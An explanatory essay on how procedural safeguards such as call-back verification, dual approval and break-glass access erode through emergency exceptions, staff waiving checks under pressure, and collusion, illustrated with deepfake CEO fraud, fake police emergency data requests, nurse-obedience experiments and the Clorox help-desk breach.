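# How procedural safeguards erode through urgency exceptions, rubber-stamping and collusion

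## What procedural safeguards do and how they fail

A procedural safeguard is a step that someone must complete before an action can go ahead, whatever anyone thinks of the action. Common examples are a phone call to confirm an instruction, a second signature on a payment and a waiting period before a transfer leaves the bank. Organisations adopt these steps so that one person who is mistaken, deceived or dishonest cannot authorise something harmful alone.

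Suppose a clerk in a company's accounts department joins a video call with fraudsters who have faked the faces and voices of the chief executive and an outside lawyer. The fake chief executive says that the company is about to buy a competitor, that the deal is secret, and that $2 million has to reach the seller's bank account by this evening. The company has never paid into that account before.

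US prosecutors allege that a criminal network worked in much this way. Three people face charges over the theft of about $129 million, according to ABC News' *3 charged in scheme to use AI to impersonate CEOs and attorneys* (2026). Prosecutors say the network used AI-generated voices and faces of executives and lawyers to trick employees into transferring millions (Edelson, *Fake CEOs, stolen millions*, 2026).

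In the imagined company, a payment to a new account requires three steps, and the first is call-back verification. J.P. Morgan describes a call-back as confirming a request by contacting the person or company directly, using contact information you already know. So the clerk hangs up, finds the chief executive's number in the company directory and calls it. The real chief executive has never heard of the acquisition, so the fraud fails.

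A better voice clone would make the clerk more confident, but the rule requires her to call the number on file however confident she is. An impersonation good enough to fool the chief executive's family therefore gains the thief no more than a clumsy one, provided that the clerk makes the call and the number reaches the right person. A fixed step like this can remove a whole class of manipulation, whereas training staff to spot fakes would only make the manipulation harder.

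In its guidelines for call-backs, J.P. Morgan tells businesses never to use a phone number that came in an email, and never to ask a supplier to ring them to validate payment instructions. A thief who controls the supplier's mailbox would see the request and make the call himself. The bank also warns against updating contact details because of an inbound call, since that would let the thief put his own number on file. Even a call to the correct number can fail if a criminal has taken over the phone line. SIM swapping, the hijacking of a victim's mobile number, was among the five leading cyber threats in complaints to the FBI in 2025, according to CyberScoop's report on the bureau's figures.

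A call-back confirms who sent a request, but not whether the request is sound. If the fraudster had deceived the real chief executive about the acquisition, she would have confirmed the payment in good faith. The second step, a signature from the finance director, addresses that case by requiring someone who did not take part in the conversation to look at the contract and the account. The third step holds any payment to a new account for 24 hours. This gives the bank, the lawyer or the supposed seller time to object, and it prevents the fraudster from using the evening deadline as pressure. Waiting before a transfer is also much easier than trying to reverse it. The FBI's *Business Email Compromise* (2024) advises victims to ask their bank for a recall immediately, because after a fraudulent transfer "time is of the essence".

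In business email compromise, a criminal poses as a colleague or supplier to redirect a payment. The FBI says it cost victims $3 billion in 2025, more than any other category except investment fraud. Most of these losses apparently didn't involve AI. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reports that the FBI attributed a little over $30 million, about 1% of the total, to AI-generated emails and cloned voices, but said its AI figures could be too low. The alleged $129 million theft by a single network gives some reason to think they are, though the two sums may cover different years and countries. A call-back works against both forged emails and cloned voices.

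### The main kinds and their origin

A requester is the person or system that wants an action approved, and a reviewer is anyone whose approval the procedure requires. Call-back verification checks the requester's identity. A four-eyes rule requires two people to approve the same action. Segregation of duties splits a transaction among different people, so that whoever authorises a payment neither holds the money nor keeps the books. A waiting period sets a minimum time between request and action, and a hard limit prohibits certain amounts or types of action regardless of who approves them.

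These are preventive controls, which act before the harm occurs. Detective controls, such as an audit of last month's payments, find the harm afterwards. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, tells managers to consider preventive controls first. The current edition of its *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025), known as the Green Book, took effect with fiscal year 2026. Under the Green Book, managers who cannot put the preventive control they want in place should strengthen and speed up detection. But the value of detection depends on the correction that follows, and money that has already left the country may be impossible to recover.

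Most of these devices come from accounting. The best-known codification is by the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission (COSO), a private body funded by five American accounting and finance associations. The Treadway Commission published a report on fraudulent financial reporting in 1987 (Financier Worldwide, *The Committee of Sponsoring Organizations returns to its fraud roots*, 2017), and COSO issued its first internal control framework five years later.

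*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial by Saltzer and Schroeder, includes separation of privilege among its eight design principles for protecting stored information. Under this principle, a lock that needs two keys is more robust than one that opens to anyone holding a single key. Saltzer and Schroeder credited R. Needham with pointing out in 1973 that this applied to computers, and illustrated it with bank safe-deposit boxes and nuclear weapons that fire only if two people each give the correct command. Once different people or organisations hold the two keys, "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust" is enough to compromise the information.

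That guarantee covers only a single breach of trust, so it doesn't apply when two keyholders agree to cheat. It covers a single deception only if the keyholders judge separately, because one forged contract can deceive them both if they both rely on it.

Two more of the 1975 principles help explain how safeguards fail. Complete mediation means that the system checks every access for authority. Saltzer and Schroeder extended this beyond normal operation to start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance, which is when people most want to get past a check quickly. Psychological acceptability means that a mechanism should be easy enough to use that people routinely apply it correctly. A well-designed safeguard that is tiresome to use violates this second principle, and it will probably soon violate the first as well, because its users will look for a way round it.

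### What the control standards concede

COSO's *Internal Control — Integrated Framework* (2013) offers "reasonable assurance", explicitly not absolute assurance, because human judgment can be faulty or biased, people make simple errors, managers can override controls, and managers, staff or outsiders can collude to get round them. The Green Book lists nearly the same limits and says they apply however well an agency designs and runs its system. COSO also says that "reasonable" does not mean controls will fail often, since they overlap and most people in an organisation are trying to do their jobs.

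Segregation of duties is the standard remedy for management override of controls. GAO says it reduces the risk of override but cannot eliminate it, because two or more employees may collude.

COSO uses "management override" to mean a departure from procedure for an illegitimate purpose, such as personal gain or making the accounts look better than they are. It calls a legitimate departure "management intervention" and says such departures are necessary because no process can anticipate every risk and condition. Interventions are generally open and follow a separate policy, while people who override a control usually leave no record and intend to hide what they did.

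An auditor can see this distinction clearly six months later, but it is of little use to the clerk on the day, because she cannot see the chief executive's purpose and the paperwork that would separate an intervention from an override does not exist yet. An impostor only has to present the secret acquisition as the kind of unusual transaction that interventions are meant for. People can also put pressure on a clerk without a story about the transaction. The Minnesota State Auditor's *Management Override* describes officials who escape controls through a strong personality, or by having "too many important things to do" to comply with them.

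An exception path is any route, written or unwritten, that lets a request avoid the normal check. COSO's argument for interventions implies that nearly every organisation will have one.

### How often a harmful request gets through

A short formula shows how much the exception path matters. Let *e* be the probability that a harmful request takes the exception path, and *a* the probability that it passes there. Let *d* be the catch rate, the probability that a reviewer stops a harmful request that reaches review. The request then succeeds with probability

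*e·a* + (1 − *e*)(1 − *d*)

The first term covers harmful requests that avoid the check, and the second covers those that reach a reviewer who misses them. The values below are illustrative and were not measured in any real organisation.

| Situation | *e* | *a* | *d* | Harmful requests that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No exceptions | 0 | – | 0.95 | 5% |
| One in five takes the exception path | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 22% |
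| Same, with a better reviewer | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.99 | 18.8% |
| Half as many exceptions, original reviewer | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 13.5% |
| One in five, with a stricter exception path | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.95 | 10% |
| Better reviewer, but more exceptions | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.99 | 23.3% |

A reviewer who catches 95% of harmful requests lets 5% through. If 20% of harmful requests instead go through an exception where 90% succeed, the exception alone lets through 18% of all harmful requests (0.2 × 0.9). The reviewer sees the other 80% and misses 5% of those, which adds 4%. In total, 22% of harmful requests get through, more than four times as many as before, even though the reviewer is just as accurate.

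Improving the reviewer now achieves little. Raising the catch rate to 99% removes four-fifths of the reviewer's mistakes, but 18.8% of harmful requests still get through, and even a perfect reviewer would leave 18%. Halving the use of the exception path lowers the total to 13.5%. In this example, tightening the path so that only three in ten harmful requests pass there lowers it further, to 10%. An exception path doesn't raise the total as long as a harmful request is no more likely to pass there than under normal review (*a* ≤ 1 − *d*).

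In the last row, *e* and *d* rise together, as they often will in practice. Suppose the company improves its review by requiring more documents, and the extra work pushes a few more requests into the exception path, raising *e* from 0.2 to 0.25. The pass rate rises to 23.3%, higher than before the reform, even though a test of review quality alone would show an improvement.

An adversary can choose the value of *e* in the formula. A thief who knows about the exception path will ask for it every time, so for him *e* is close to 1, his chance of success is close to *a*, and the reviewer's skill has almost no effect. An organisation that tracks its exception rate can miss this because it normally counts all requests, and nearly all of them are honest. It may find that 2% of payments skip the call-back and conclude that the risk is small.

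Each documented type of failure changes one or more of these quantities. Emergency exceptions written into the rules, such as the one that lets police request customer data without a court order when a life is in danger, keep *e* above zero, and anyone who can imitate an emergency can exploit them. Staff create unwritten exceptions when they waive a check under pressure from a superior or a customer. Approval fatigue, the decline in a reviewer's attention as requests accumulate, lowers *d*. Adding a second reviewer who trusts the first hardly raises *d*. When people repeatedly skip a step and nothing bad follows, skipping it becomes normal practice, and *e* rises without anyone deciding that it should. Collusion between requester and reviewer reduces *d* to zero for the requests that the safeguard was meant to stop.

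## Emergency exceptions written into the rules

Many safeguards include an emergency exception because a normally sensible step can do serious harm when someone's life depends on speed. A hospital may restrict each patient's record to the staff treating that patient, but a doctor faced with an unconscious stranger cannot wait for an administrator to give her access. *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems* (2009), a Norwegian doctoral thesis, argues that care is often too unpredictable for strict access rules, so clinicians must be able to bypass them in a crisis.

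American law makes a similar exception for the police. As Apple explains in its transparency report for the second half of 2025, a company may voluntarily disclose customer information if it believes in good faith that someone is in imminent danger of death or serious physical injury.

The claim of an emergency comes from the requester, and the reviewer usually cannot check it before she has to decide. Refusing also looks much riskier than complying. If she turns down a real request, someone may die and everyone will know who refused, but she may never hear about a stranger's address that leaked because she granted a false one.

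Suppose she thinks that a request is genuine with probability *p*. Let *L* be the harm from refusing a genuine request and *H* the harm from granting a false one. Granting has the lower expected harm when (1 − *p*)*H* is less than *pL*, which means whenever

*p* > *H* / (*H* + *L*)

If she counts a preventable death as 50 times as bad as a leaked address, the threshold is 1/51, or about 2%. She would then grant a request even if she were 95% sure it was fake. The requester also influences *L*, because he chooses the emergency. Changing the story from a missing adult to a kidnapped child lowers the threshold further without making the story more likely to be true. With a fast and reliable check, she could spend ten minutes finding out whether the request was real instead of choosing at once between two bad outcomes.

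### How a false emergency obtains customer data

An emergency data request is a police request for customer data without a court order, justified by imminent danger to life. In an ordinary US investigation, officers who want to know who owns an account send the company a warrant or a subpoena. A judge must approve a warrant, but prosecutors and police can issue many subpoenas themselves, according to Verizon's *United States Transparency Report* for the first half of 2026. Krebs on Security (2022), a cybercrime news site, reports that the company's legal team typically complies with either if the documents are in order and the email appears to come from a real police domain.

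An emergency request doesn't require the documents that this process normally does. Verizon instead asks an officer to certify in writing that a danger of death or serious physical injury requires disclosure without delay. The company then relies mainly on the officer's word and email address.

Krebs on Security described hackers who got into police email accounts by trying officers' passwords from earlier breaches, or who broke into a police agency's website and created new email accounts there. In early 2022 Discord, a chat platform, answered one fake request for the internet address history of accounts linked to an 18-year-old in Indiana. Discord had verified that the request came from a law enforcement agency's account, but learned only later that a criminal had taken the account over.

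Four years later the same gap exposed customers of Revolut, a British financial technology company. Revolut confirmed that it had disclosed sensitive data after emergency requests from a genuine government email account (Martin, 2026, *Revolut handed customer data to fraudsters using government email account*). According to *Revolut gave away customers' data* (International Cyber Digest, 2026), the fraudsters seem to have targeted wealthy people, many of them in cryptocurrency businesses; their message passed domain authentication, and they obtained passport copies, verification selfies and full transaction histories. Domain authentication confirms that an email came from the domain it names, but not that an official sent it. As companies get better at spotting forged addresses, thieves therefore have more reason to steal real ones.

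In 2025 the American internet provider Charter Communications gave a New York gamer's name, home address, phone numbers and email address to hackers posing as a Florida police officer. TechSpot, summarising an investigation by the magazine *WIRED*, reports that the hackers had registered the Jacksonville sheriff's domain name with .us instead of .org. They used real officers' names and badge numbers and spoofed the department's phone number. One of them, who calls himself Exempt, said the job took 20 minutes. He also claimed to have made as many as 500 such requests and to have earned more than $18,000 in a single month, but he has reason to exaggerate because he sells this illegal service.

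Call-backs are harder here than in banking. A bank usually has its customer's number on file, but a technology company may never have dealt with the police force in question, and the United States alone has about 18,000 forces. Mark Rasch, a former federal prosecutor, told Krebs on Security that no validated master list exists of the people authorised to make these requests, and that such a list would change all the time. An Amazon employee's call to confirm an emailed request apparently reached the hackers, who gave *WIRED* a recording of it. Amazon says it blocked the impersonator after noticing irregularities.

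Some impostors take much less trouble. 404 Media's *Verizon Gave Phone Data to Armed Stalker Who Posed as Cop* describes a man who allegedly obtained a woman's address and phone logs from Verizon by writing from a ProtonMail account rather than a government address. He threatened her, then drove to where he believed she lived, armed with a knife. Police arrested him, and he faced fraud and stalking charges, according to 404 Media's *Verizon Gave Her Data to a Stalker*. Leaking an address can therefore also get someone killed, so a reviewer who assumes that *H* is always small will comply too readily.

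### Prices, compliance rates and suspected fraud

The FBI's *Easy Access to Information for Conducting Fraudulent Emergency Data Requests*, a notice to private companies dated 4 November 2024, warned of an increase in criminal forum posts about such requests. It said that criminals exploit the need for urgency to cut short the analysis a request should receive. One seller offered lessons for $100. Another criminal sent PayPal a request about a supposed child-trafficking investigation, with a case number and a legal code, but PayPal refused it. Reviewers can evidently catch some fakes even when the request is alarming and detailed.

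Krebs on Security (2024) found a seller called Pwnstar who charged $1,000 to $3,000 for each successful request. He claimed to control government email accounts in more than 25 countries and offered a full refund if the company didn't hand over the data. A teenager had advertised a similar service in April 2021 for $100 to $250. Two sellers' asking prices cannot establish a trend, and the higher price might reflect stronger demand or better defences. Even the higher price is small for a thief whose target holds a fortune in cryptocurrency.

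The security writer Bruce Schneier compares the emergency route to a backdoor in encryption, which criminals will use once it exists for the police (Schneier on Security's *Criminals Exploiting FBI Emergency Data Requests* (2024)). Criminals have the same incentive to exploit both, but a company can have an employee check emergency requests by phone, so how easily a criminal gets through depends partly on the company's checks.

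Overall compliance figures don't show how often companies grant emergency requests. Verizon's *U.S. Transparency Report* for the second half of 2023 lists 127,876 law enforcement demands, of which 36,033, or 28%, were emergency requests. Verizon released records in response to about 90% of all demands, including subpoenas, warrants and court orders, but gave no separate rate for emergencies. Krebs on Security nevertheless used the 90% figure to illustrate very high compliance with emergency requests. The other 10% were not all refusals, because often the phone number belonged to another provider and Verizon had nothing to release.

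By the first half of 2026, emergency requests had fallen to 20% of Verizon's total, 35,001 out of 173,827. The share fell because subpoenas and warrants multiplied, while the number of emergency requests has stayed between 32,000 and 38,000 in every half-year since late 2019. An auditor who tracked only the share would have seen an improvement, even though police were using the exception about as often as before.

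Apple does publish a rate for emergencies alone. It received 3,343 emergency requests worldwide in the second half of 2025 and provided data in response to 2,652, or 79%. It rejected or challenged 258 and provided nothing for the other 433, for example because it held no matching data. Excluding those 433, 91% succeeded. Most requests presumably came from real police officers, so even this figure doesn't measure the chance that a false request passes, the *a* in the earlier formula.

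Kodex, a company that screens police requests for technology firms, comes closer to measuring suspicious requests. It told Krebs on Security that it had processed 1,597 emergency requests in twelve months and that 485 of them (about 30%) had failed a second-level verification. The share of fraudulent requests could be higher or lower than 30%, because a genuine officer might fail the check by filling in a form wrongly or not answering in time, and a thief with full control of an officer's account might pass it. The invented values below all produce the same 30% failure rate.

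| Requests that are fraudulent | Fraudulent requests that fail | Genuine requests that fail | All requests that fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90% | 27% | 30% |
| 30% | 100% | 0% | 30% |
| 50% | 60% | 0% | 30% |

To choose between these, Kodex would have to follow up the 485 failures and a sample of the requests that passed. Even then, the answer would apply only to its clients, about 60 companies at the time. Criminals may avoid those companies because of the extra check, which would make fraud more common elsewhere.

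### Exceptions that become routine without an attacker

Break-glass access is emergency access that users grant themselves, normally leaving a log entry for later audit. Because the same person requests and approves access, nobody else can stop an improper request at the time, and the safeguard depends entirely on someone reviewing the log afterward.

Rostad and Edsberg (2006), in *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, examined the access logs of a Norwegian hospital whose record system relied heavily on such exceptions. Staff used them so often and so widely that Rostad and Edsberg no longer considered them exceptions. The log was too big to audit for misuse, and many entries gave a ready-made or uninformative reason. If a hospital logged 1,000 overrides a day and an auditor spent five minutes on each, auditing one day's entries would take about 83 hours. An employee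 looking up a neighbour's diagnosis could choose a common reason from the menu, making her entry look like the others.

All of this can happen with honest staff. When the ordinary rules don't match how a ward works, people with a good reason to see a record are blocked on every shift, and the override is the quickest way to open it. Once most overrides have nothing to do with an emergency, an auditor can no longer treat an override as a sign that something unusual has happened.

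The logs were still useful where staff had typed an informative reason, which Rostad and Edsberg could use as a starting point for redesigning the normal rules. If nurses break the glass every night for patients who have just changed wards, for instance, the hospital can automatically give the new ward's nurses access when a patient is transferred. This reduces the exception rate without refusing anyone in an emergency, and leaves a shorter log to audit. *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems* reaches a similar conclusion, that access rules should fit the process of care.

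Software might help to read the rest. Yeng, Nweke and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice*, note that hospitals must check self-authorised access for abuse, but the volume of data makes this hard by hand. They tested several machine-learning methods on simulated logs. The highest recall (the share of bad accesses found) was 97.7%. The highest precision (the share of flagged accesses that were bad) was just 65.5%, though it rose to 99.8% when the methods only had to separate malicious from non-malicious behaviour.

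Real logs would probably be harder to screen, because misuse is likely to be rare. Suppose one access in 1,000 is improper, and a program finds 97.7% of those while wrongly flagging 1% of the proper ones. Auditors would then face about ten false alarms for every real case it found. That is far less work than reading the whole log, but someone still has to investigate each alarm carefully.

Software teams normally test a change, approve it and release it gradually, but they may shorten these steps for an urgent security fix because every day of delay leaves a known flaw open to attackers. The emergency is often real and the requester honest, but the fix itself can break the system.

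The Associated Press, in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (November 2026), reports that organisations are racing to patch flaws found by AI, and that this hurried patching can cause glitches. The US director of national intelligence attributed an outage at the National Security Agency that month to such patching. If AI finds a growing number of urgent flaws, a team that hurries every fix will fully test a shrinking share of its changes, even if each decision to hurry is reasonable.

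### Which remedy addresses which weakness

Calling the police agency back guards against requests sent from a stolen or imitated email account, provided that the company looks up the agency's number itself. The FBI recommends contacting the sender and the originating authority only if the reviewer becomes suspicious, but a good forgery gives her no reason to be. Requiring a call to the agency for every emergency request would not depend on her suspicion.

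A large company could handle the workload. Verizon received 35,001 emergency requests in the first half of 2026, or about 190 a day. At ten minutes each, the calls would take about 32 hours of staff time a day. Reaching the right person at a small police station at three in the morning may be harder.

Verizon already promises something similar for members of Congress. In February 2026 its general counsel for consumer business told a Senate subcommittee that, before producing a member's records, the company would consult its senior leadership and contact law enforcement officials to verify that they wanted that member's records (Miller (2026), in *Testimony of Chris Miller*). The change followed a dispute over subpoenas from 2023 that covered lawmakers' phone numbers, not fake emergencies. Miller did not announce similar checks for ordinary customers.

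Relying on a requester's track record saves time in an emergency, because most of the checking has already happened. Kodex gives officials with a long history of valid requests a higher score than someone sending an emergency request for the first time. It also pools information, so one client's discovery of a fake request can protect the others. But a thief who takes over a trusted officer's account also gets the officer's score, and an honest officer from a small force may face her first real emergency with no history. Exempt says his group sent requests through Kodex from compromised accounts before Kodex locked them out. Many companies haven't adopted even this much. TechSpot reports that Kodex reviewed a directory of more than 700 companies' legal contacts and found that over 80% still accepted requests by email.

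In 2021 a group of US senators proposed that courts sign their orders digitally so that companies could detect forged ones. Forgers could still send fake emergency requests, because these come without a court order.

Time limits on access reduce how long a mistaken approval can cause harm. The FBI advises organisations to grant administrator access to computer systems only for a set period, after which the account switches off automatically. An Arizona bill, *missing children; emergency information requests*, similarly gives no authority to track a phone beyond the emergency period. Time limits help when access continues over time, as with a live location feed or an open patient record, but they can't undo a disclosure that has already happened, such as a stalker reading someone's home address.

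A review after the disclosure can check an emergency claim that nobody had time to check beforehand. Under the Arizona bill, the parent or police agency behind a request must submit an affidavit to a court within 48 hours of the disclosure. Cloudflare's *Transparency Report* for the second half of 2023 describes a less strict version, in which the internet company asks the police to obtain the normal legal papers when time permits. A company that insisted on receiving those papers by a deadline would be more likely to detect an impostor, who would have to forge a court document as well or miss the deadline.

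Such a review cannot retrieve the data, and the threat of punishment deters a doctor or police officer whose name is in the log more than it deters an anonymous hacker abroad. But it can still expose a compromised account before the thief uses it to request data from another company. If Exempt's claim of 500 requests is even roughly accurate, stopping an impostor after his first success would prevent most of the harm.

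The incentive to comply is harder to change, and one bill would strengthen it. The U.S. Congress' *Kelsey Smith Act* (2026), introduced in the House on 2 March, would require companies to disclose location information to police or emergency call centres in an emergency. That would help when a company wrongly refuses a real request, a risk that any limit on overrides has to take into account. But it would also give a reviewer with doubts less freedom to refuse, unless the law gave her time to make the call.

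## Checks that staff waive under pressure

Staff also waive checks when no rule allows it, often because a senior person wants something done or because the caller sounds like any other. These unwritten exceptions rarely leave a record, unlike doctors' break-glass overrides, which a hospital can count. Some of the best evidence on unwritten exceptions comes from researchers who staged the requests themselves.

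### Nurses and an unknown doctor

In 1966 Charles Hofling and colleagues published an experiment in which a stranger telephoned 22 hospital nurses on night duty. He introduced himself as Dr Smith from the psychiatry department and told each nurse to give a patient 20 mg of a drug called Astroten, twice the maximum daily dose on the label. He said he was in a desperate hurry and would sign the authorisation when he arrived in about ten minutes.

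Hospital rules barred nurses from giving medication on telephone instructions, and Astroten was not on the ward's stock list. Yet 21 of the 22 nurses went to give the dose, according to Simply Psychology's *Hofling Hospital Experiment (1966)*. A hidden observer stopped each of them before the patient received anything, and the pills were sugar.

In interviews afterwards, about half of the 21 nurses said they had not noticed that the dose was too high. The rest said they had assumed that a doctor's dose must be safe. The nurses also said that many doctors gave orders by telephone and became very annoyed if a nurse refused. The ban on telephone orders had therefore probably lapsed before Dr Smith rang, and he used an exception that real doctors had already made common.

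Rank and Jacobson tried to replicate the result in 1977 under conditions closer to ordinary hospital work. They telephoned 18 nurses and ordered an overdose of Valium, a sedative that nurses knew well. Two prepared to give it. The other 16 tried to check the order, according to Spiegeloog, an Amsterdam psychology magazine.

| | Hofling and colleagues, 1966 | Rank and Jacobson, 1977 |
|---|---|---|
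| Name the caller used | A doctor unknown to the nurse | A real doctor the nurse knew |
| Drug | Invented | Familiar |
| Colleagues to consult | None available | Available |
| Nurses who went to give the overdose | 21 of 22 (95%) | 2 of 18 (11%) |

With samples this small, the true compliance rate could plausibly lie anywhere from 77% to almost 100% in Hofling's conditions, and from 1% to 35% in Rank and Jacobson's. The ranges don't overlap, so chance is a poor explanation. But Rank and Jacobson changed three things at once, and the studies were eleven years apart, so nobody can say which change mattered most. Knowing the drug gave the nurses a reason to doubt the order, and colleagues nearby made it easy to act on that doubt. Knowing the doctor could have raised or lowered compliance, since nurses might trust a doctor they knew more but also find it easier to ring back.

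Colleagues in the room don't always stop a wrong order. In a 2020 simulation, Delaloye and colleagues had a senior doctor give an incorrect drug order to 48 teams resuscitating a child, and 24 teams followed it. Teams were more likely to follow it when the doctor behaved more hierarchically and when team members challenged one another poorly.

### Why a help-desk reset defeats a strong login

A company's help desk takes a similar call whenever an employee is locked out. Logging in normally requires multi-factor authentication, which combines a password with a second proof, such as a code sent to the employee's phone. Account recovery has to work for someone who has forgotten the password and lost the phone, so the help-desk agent must be able to replace both.

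An impostor who persuades a help desk agent to reset an employee's login doesn't have to break the password or the phone verification. He receives a new password, registers his own phone and then passes every login check as the employee. However strong those checks are, the account is only as secure as the identity check the agent makes before a reset.

Identity checks at help desks are easy to drop. Help desks commonly judge agents by how quickly they finish a call and how many problems they solve at the first attempt, and identity checks make both figures worse. Almost all callers are genuine, too. If one caller in 10,000 is an impostor, an agent who handles 30 resets a day will average 333 working days between impostors. She could skip every check for well over a year and have shorter calls, happier callers and no sign that anything was wrong.

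### Clorox and Cognizant

Clorox, the American maker of bleach and other household goods, alleges that its help desk failed in this way. In July 2025 it sued Cognizant, the technology contractor that had run the desk for more than a decade, over a cyberattack in August 2023. No court has yet ruled on Clorox's account, but the complaint includes partial transcripts of the calls.

Clorox says it told Cognizant never to reset anyone's credentials without first verifying their identity. According to The Record's *Clorox lawsuit says help-desk contractors handed over passwords in 2023 cyberattack*, new guidelines in January 2023 told agents to use MyID, a tool that verified callers and let them reset their own passwords. If MyID was unavailable, agents had to ask for the caller's username and manager's name. Clorox's service desk manager also met the Cognizant team's managers every week to go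 over the rules.

On 11 August 2023 a hacker called a support agent and asked for a new password to a Clorox employee's account with Okta, a login service. The agent asked him to connect to the company's private network. When he said he had no password for that either, the agent reset both passwords. He then said his multi-factor authentication wasn't working, and the agent reset that too.

He called twice more that day about the same employee and obtained two more resets. He also had the agent change the phone number that received the employee's login codes. Clorox says the agent never verified who he was. Its rules also required an email to the employee and the employee's manager after a password reset, but the agent allegedly sent none. The emails would have given them a chance to object.

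The hacker used this first account to gather information and pick out a second employee, who worked in IT security. Two more calls to the help desk got him access to that person's account, which had privileged access to the network. Clorox says it discovered the intrusion after three hours, but had to take its systems offline, pause manufacturing and process orders by hand. It puts the damage at $380 million, including $49 million spent on repairs. Most of the rest came from products it could not ship.

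Insurance Journal's *Lawsuit Says Clorox Hackers Got Passwords Simply by Asking* quotes part of one call. The hacker says, "I don't have a password, so I can't connect," and the agent offers to provide one. In the quoted exchange, the hacker mentions no deadline and claims no special rank, whereas Dr Smith had a title and a patient who supposedly needed the drug at once.

The number of successful calls also suggests that the check had lapsed before the hacker called. If agents skipped it on one call in ten, independently each time, five skipped checks in a row would happen once in 100,000 attempts. If they skipped it on eight calls in ten, it would happen about a third of the time. The calls may not have been independent, though, since one careless agent could have taken several of them. Hackers who try many companies will also eventually reach a careless agent somewhere. Recordings of ordinary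 reset calls from the preceding weeks, if Cognizant kept them, would be much better evidence.

Cognizant replied that Clorox had hired it for "a narrow scope of help desk services", which it reasonably performed, and that it did not manage Clorox's cybersecurity. It also called Clorox's own defences inept. Maxie Reynolds, a social engineering expert not involved in the case, told Reuters that a fair evaluation would need the full transcripts, but that if the hackers really only had to ask, this was negligence and not social engineering.

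Cognizant's criticism of Clorox is partly fair. An outsider can often work out an employee's username from an email address and find the manager's name on a networking site, so an agent who followed the fallback rule exactly might still have let the hacker in. Clorox was also responsible for a network design that let one stolen IT account put so much at risk, but neither point explains why an agent would ask no questions at all.

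In March 2026 a California judge threw out a claim of intentional misrepresentation but let most of Clorox's suit against Cognizant continue (Atkins, 2026, *Cognizant Must Face Clorox's $380M Suit Over Login Sharing*). Their 2013 contract capped damages, but according to Hunton's *Can You Bypass a Liability Cap?*, the cap had exceptions for gross negligence and data-related obligations, and the court declined to strike out the $380 million claim at this stage.

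Two extra minutes of checking on each of 10,000 calls comes to 333 hours of work, or about $10,000 at $30 an hour. That is far less than the $49 million Clorox says it spent on repairs. But the contractor may have to pay for the extra minutes, while its client bears most of the loss from a break-in. A low cap on the contractor's liability further weakens its incentive to check carefully, though an exception to the cap for gross negligence restores some of it.

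### Marks & Spencer and Arup

Hackers attacked the British retailer Marks & Spencer in April 2025. Its chairman, Archie Norman, told a parliamentary committee in July that they had got in through a sophisticated impersonation involving a third party. The company stopped taking online orders for about six weeks and estimated the cost to its operating profit at around £300 million. Tata Consultancy Services, which provided help-desk support to the retailer, said that none of its systems or users had been compromised.

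Marks & Spencer has not published the conversation, so outsiders cannot tell whether the impostor passed the identity check or an agent skipped it. The company needs a harder check if he passed, but if an agent skipped it, a harder check could make matters worse by giving staff more reason to avoid it. Neither company's description settles the question, because the victim of an attack has a motive to call it sophisticated and a company suing its contractor has a motive to call it crude.

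In early 2024 a finance employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, received a message about a secret transaction, apparently from the firm's chief financial officer in Britain. The employee suspected a scam, but was reassured by a video call with what looked and sounded like the finance chief and several colleagues, all of whom were AI-generated fakes. The employee then made 15 transfers totalling HK$200 million, about $25 million.

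The video call felt like verification, but the fraudsters had arranged it and were only repeating their claim in a more convincing form. The fraud came to light when the employee later contacted head office. If the employee had done so before the first transfer, using contact details already on file, the firm would probably have lost nothing.

Arup's loss was unusually large, but business email compromise is common. Victims reported losses to the FBI of about $2.9 billion in 2023, $2.8 billion in 2024 and $3 billion in 2025. It is hard to tell from these totals whether companies are getting better at checking payments, because they exclude unreported frauds and attempts that a clerk stopped with a phone call, and the number of attempts may have varied widely between years.

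### Whether urgency is the active ingredient

Hofling's caller said he was in a hurry, but every nurse heard the same story, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of his urgency from that of his title or the ward's habits. It therefore cannot test the common advice to treat urgency as the main warning sign of fraud. His deadline was also a weak reason to break the rule, because he had promised to be there in ten minutes and the nurse could have waited for him to sign.

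In Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, an experimenter told participants to give another person what they believed were increasingly severe electric shocks. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) combined 21 versions of the experiment with 740 participants, 43.6% of whom continued to the maximum voltage. Eight factors affected obedience, including how legitimate, directive and consistent the experimenter was, how far he was from the participant, and whether other people pressed the participant to disobey. Time pressure was not among the eight, but Milgram had not set out to test it.

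Phishing experiments, in which researchers send people harmless imitations of scam emails, come closer to the tricks that fraudsters use. Wright, Jensen and colleagues sent such messages to more than 2,600 people for a study published in 2014. People were more vulnerable to techniques that left them feeling free to choose, which doesn't fit well with the idea that scams work mainly by making people feel forced. In 2018 Williams, Hinds and Joinson reported on nine simulated phishing emails sent to 62,000 employees of one organisation, and found that people were more likely to click on emails with cues of authority. But the nine emails differed in many ways besides their cues, and clicking a link isn't the same as waiving a check that an employer requires.

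Pressure can make people more willing to object. In *A behavioural study of obedience in health professional students* (Violato, Witschen and colleagues, 2021), students assisted an actor playing a senior doctor who repeatedly tried and failed to insert a breathing tube into a mannequin. A second actor, playing the patient's distraught sister, questioned some of the students while they worked. These students challenged the doctor more often than the others did, although the researchers were testing whether the extra mental load would make them more obedient. Perhaps the sister's alarm made the danger harder to ignore.

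Across both conditions, 21 of the 59 students did not challenge the doctor directly, even though all had practised speaking up in a training session about two weeks earlier. A short writing exercise, designed to make students see themselves as people who speak up, had no significant effect.

Staff may waive a check even without urgency if the requester seems legitimate and people already skip the check, as the Clorox transcript suggests. Rank and Jacobson's nurses consulted other people, and a deadline probably does most of its harm by discouraging reviewers from doing that. If so, a call-back on every request will cover the calm callers whom staff trained to watch for urgent language will miss.

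### How much call-backs help

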